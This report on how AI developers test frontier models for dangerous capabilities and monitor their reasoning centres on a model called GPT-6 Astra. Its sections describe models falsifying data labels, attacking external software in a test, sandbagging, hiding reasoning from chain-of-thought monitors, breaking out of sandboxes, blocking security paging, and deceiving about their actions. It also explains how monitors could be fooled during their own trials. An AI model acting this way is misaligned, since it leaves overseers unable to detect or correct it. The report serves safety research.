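Irregular disabled the evaluation involved and cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source. It also plans to recheck its fictional names before each run in case someone has registered a matching domain. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

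Anthropic's practices are the closest of these measures to a shared standard, but they bind only evaluators that work with its models. In August Irregular promised a white paper on best practice without giving a date, and OpenAI said it would bring together other AI companies, evaluators and national institutes to agree on shared practices. A common standard would spread good checks quickly, but if it left out a check, every evaluator that follows it could miss the same problem. Anthropic's practices leave most of the checking to the contractor, whose mistake caused the original problem. A company can reduce that dependence by testing the contractor's sandbox itself and keeping its own live record of the network traffic.

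## Capability tests and readable reasoning as early warning for AI

AI companies hire contractors such as Irregular to test how dangerous a new model is. Even a well-isolated test is useful only if the company gets the result in time to act on it. Developers' safety plans depend on two assumptions. The first is that tests will reveal a dangerous capability early enough for developers to add safeguards. The second is that a model with a harmful plan will write the plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

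### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. Many frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

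OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release.

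The rule for Critical models is hard to follow, because a company cannot test a model until it has trained at least an early version. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra when it concluded on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which means some work had gone ahead without them. Many of these workloads were still waiting for secure environments nearly two weeks later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

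OpenAI could pause its own work to make time for the safeguards, which the supervisors at Buncefield could not easily do with the pipeline. But the framework had not required OpenAI to test early enough to avoid the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the industry's older frameworks had focused on the release of finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising its framework in August.

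### How early the alarm has to sound

A test result starts to go out of date as soon as the company resumes training. METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, Britain's AISI estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a version of the measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

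If growth is steady, a company can calculate how far below the dangerous level it needs to set its alarm:

alarm level = dangerous level / 2^((test interval + time to add safeguards) / doubling time)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon reaches 40 hours. The company tests every three months and needs three more months to add safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level at one test, so the alarm comes three months later and the safeguards are ready three months after that. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, over those six months, so the alarm level can be at most 40 / 2.8, or about 14 hours. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the limit would be just under 10 hours.

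Growth is not always steady, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI measured the time horizon of OpenAI's models on mathematics problems when they could not write out any reasoning. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times as long. AISI warns that the second figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If a dangerous capability jumped that much between two tests, a model could go from below the alarm level to well past the dangerous level. An AI company learns how fast a capability is growing only by testing the next model, so it cannot work out its margins in advance as a fuel depot can from its pipeline's flow rate.

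### Tests that reach their limit

A test *saturates* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. The reading then stays still while the capability keeps rising, just as the level on the control-room screen at Buncefield stayed still while the tank kept filling. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the example, METR could reliably check for the alarm level of 14 hours but not the dangerous level of 40 hours.

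OpenAI has the same problem with its biology tests. It uses four of them to judge whether a model reaches the High level, and Astra passed the threshold on three. Two of those three may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

One result also depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge had a threshold of 80 per cent, the score of a panel of experts. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63 per cent, and declined to answer others fully because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted those answers as correct, the score rose to 54, or 90 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere between the two scores, so the test does not show whether Astra reached the threshold.

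OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or more training might reveal more. The tests can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. This makes it sensible to require safeguards whenever developers cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In 2024, Anthropic started from the same point when it sketched safety arguments for an imaginary model whose developers could not rule out a catastrophic capability.

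The drawback of this precaution is that once a test saturates below the dangerous level, it can't rule out danger in any later models, so they all trigger the alarm. The company then has to apply its strictest safeguards to every model or find another way to decide which ones need them.

Tests can also fail to cover a danger at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Employees using it saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

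Other tests have revealed problems before a model reached the public. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Models that recognise a test

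A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Developers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions this in its reasoning.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, spent three days testing a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples, compared with 28 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.5, at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

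Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra a simulated hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Astra attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the result is less worrying. AISI was cautious about this explanation because models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did during Anthropic's tests.

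A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately score badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats this as a research topic and sets no thresholds for it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in an experiment, its score fell from 85 to 69 per cent. A drop of that size would have lowered the adjusted score on the laboratory test from 90 per cent to below the threshold of 80.

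Nobody has shown that Astra deliberately gives wrong answers without being instructed to. But a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake, so testers usually need the model's reasoning to tell them apart. The planning assumption about tests therefore depends partly on the one about readable reasoning.

### Why readable reasoning is fragile

A mid-2025 paper mentioned by Gizmodo described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Its many authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve hard problems, and a monitor can read it. But the text may omit things that influenced the answer, and training can change what a model writes.

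One danger is that developers might train on the reasoning itself. Automatic graders help set the rewards in reinforcement learning. If a grader can see the reasoning and marks down a suspicious plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally given graders access to the reasoning of several models during training. This affected 1.5 per cent of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of training episodes for three models. OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed about the same.

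Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused him. His main reservation was that OpenAI's comparison might have missed a change in 1 per cent of the scores, which could still involve a lot of training. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, 1 per cent of the affected 1.5 per cent would be 1.5 billion tokens, more than most experiments on this question have used. That much training might have taught a model to leave out rare remarks about misaligned goals without changing the overall measure, although the reviewer put the chance at only about 3 per cent.

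He also thought such a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. In that case, developers could still detect an attack in progress but would lose the earlier evidence that one was likely.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a more encouraging result. Its researchers gave 13 models simple instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the test included more than 13,000 tasks and that the models mostly failed. A model that cannot avoid a word in its reasoning probably cannot reliably keep a plan out of it either.

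### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

That reassurance lasted about six months. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on four measurements that OpenAI published in September.

| Measurement | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, in AISI's samples | AISI | 48 per cent | 93 per cent |
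| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance caught by a monitor that reads only the reasoning, when the model has orders to hide it | OpenAI | Nearly 100 per cent | Under 11 per cent |

The last row matters most for early warning. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has underperformed on purpose, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of such cases, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If it catches 11 per cent, the chance falls only to 9 per cent, so the developer learns almost nothing. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring did no better, catching almost no underperformance from either model on the multiple-choice test. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

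These results come from a model instructed to hide something. Without such instructions, Astra's reasoning was still less informative than its predecessor's in most tests, mainly because it was shorter. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more, but in a few tests its reasoning justified an answer as if Astra had reached it independently, when something else had influenced it. In one experiment, Astra also wrote much less after researchers merely told it that a monitor was present.

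OpenAI does not know what caused the change. It is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that the model's architecture was not the cause. Unlike in earlier models, control over the reasoning grew in Astra during reinforcement learning. This growth was accompanied by a greater ability to work without written reasoning. If more capable models need less written reasoning, later models will probably be even harder to monitor.

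Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its computation internally before producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

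### Monitoring as one layer

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain. After release, when the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

OpenAI's regular monitors also have access to the agent's actions, which are much harder to hide than its reasoning. When researchers ordered Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. In a separate test, such a monitor caught Astra every time it broke out of a sandbox. OpenAI also asked Astra to secretly solve long mathematical problems while writing software. Astra solved some of them, but the monitor detected it every time.

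This is good evidence that an imperfect monitor still catches much of the behaviour that would do the most damage. Destructive actions are conspicuous, and a plan that requires long reasoning leaves a lot of text to read. Monitors are less effective against small acts that look like ordinary work. In a sabotage test, a specially written monitor with a high tolerance for false alarms caught almost everything. But Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular system from paging the security team.

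A monitor can rely on written reasoning only for tasks that the model cannot do without it, and the mathematics results also show how this limit could move. If the next model improved on Astra's 30.9 minutes by the same factor as Astra improved on its predecessor, the limit would be more than four hours. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

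Another problem is that much of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from the monitors. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with both Astra and its predecessor, and its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the predecessor. This suggests that such behaviour fell by about half, if the monitor catches it equally well in both models. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often, Astra could have misbehaved just as much. The flags mostly concern actions, which monitors could read slightly better in Astra's case, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain than the figures suggest.

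OpenAI says that if later models bring similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that the industry should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

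OpenAI favours basing the threshold on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower values mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the company's figures on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a recent model. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a limit and stay within it until they had, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

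Perplexity does not saturate as easily as quiz scores, and a perplexity limit would set an explicit margin between the level that triggers an alarm and the level considered dangerous. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies measure perplexity on different data, and that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model could therefore become dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

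### What a safety case would have to show

Engineers in several industries bring such evidence together in a *safety case*, a documented argument of the kind OpenAI plans to require for its monitoring. Six British industries use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how AI developers could use them. That report and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie the argument to a particular setting. The setting matters because a model that is safe in a sealed laboratory may not be safe with internet access.

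OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

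A safety case for a training run could start with capability tests, which show what the model might be able to do. The developer then argues that the sandbox can contain a model with those abilities, and that if the sandbox fails, a monitor will detect the failure and a person will stop the run in time.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model tries to escape during a run, a 1 in 20 chance that the sandbox fails if it does, and a 1 in 5 chance that the monitor or the response then fails. If these are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

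Suppose the model is more capable than the tests suggested, because it underperformed or the tests were saturated. The same capability could help it break the sandbox and keep its plans out of its reasoning. If the sandbox then fails half the time and the monitor fails 4 times in 5, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. All three parts of the argument have failed together because the model was underestimated.

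To support the lower figure, a developer would need to measure how often the monitor misses the attempts that get through the sandbox. Its miss rate on all attempts could be much lower, because clumsy attempts are easier to catch. The developer could also instruct a test model to do badly on capability tests, escape and hide its reasoning in the same run, then count how often all the protections fail together. At least one monitor should work without the chain of thought, for example by using network records. A second language model reading the same text would add less, since language models tend to make the same mistakes.

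OpenAI found that Astra could make its reasoning less revealing on request, but not more revealing. A model that wanted to mislead its developers could defeat even these trials simply by behaving normally while they tested the monitor and becoming less readable afterwards, so that the monitor passed its proof test but failed in use.

Outside assessors could provide some of the missing evidence. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity.

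*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because if the reasoning behind subversion is not detectable, finding no attempts in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo should therefore test detectability first, using models it has instructed to hide something.

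Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and explain how that limits the report's conclusions.
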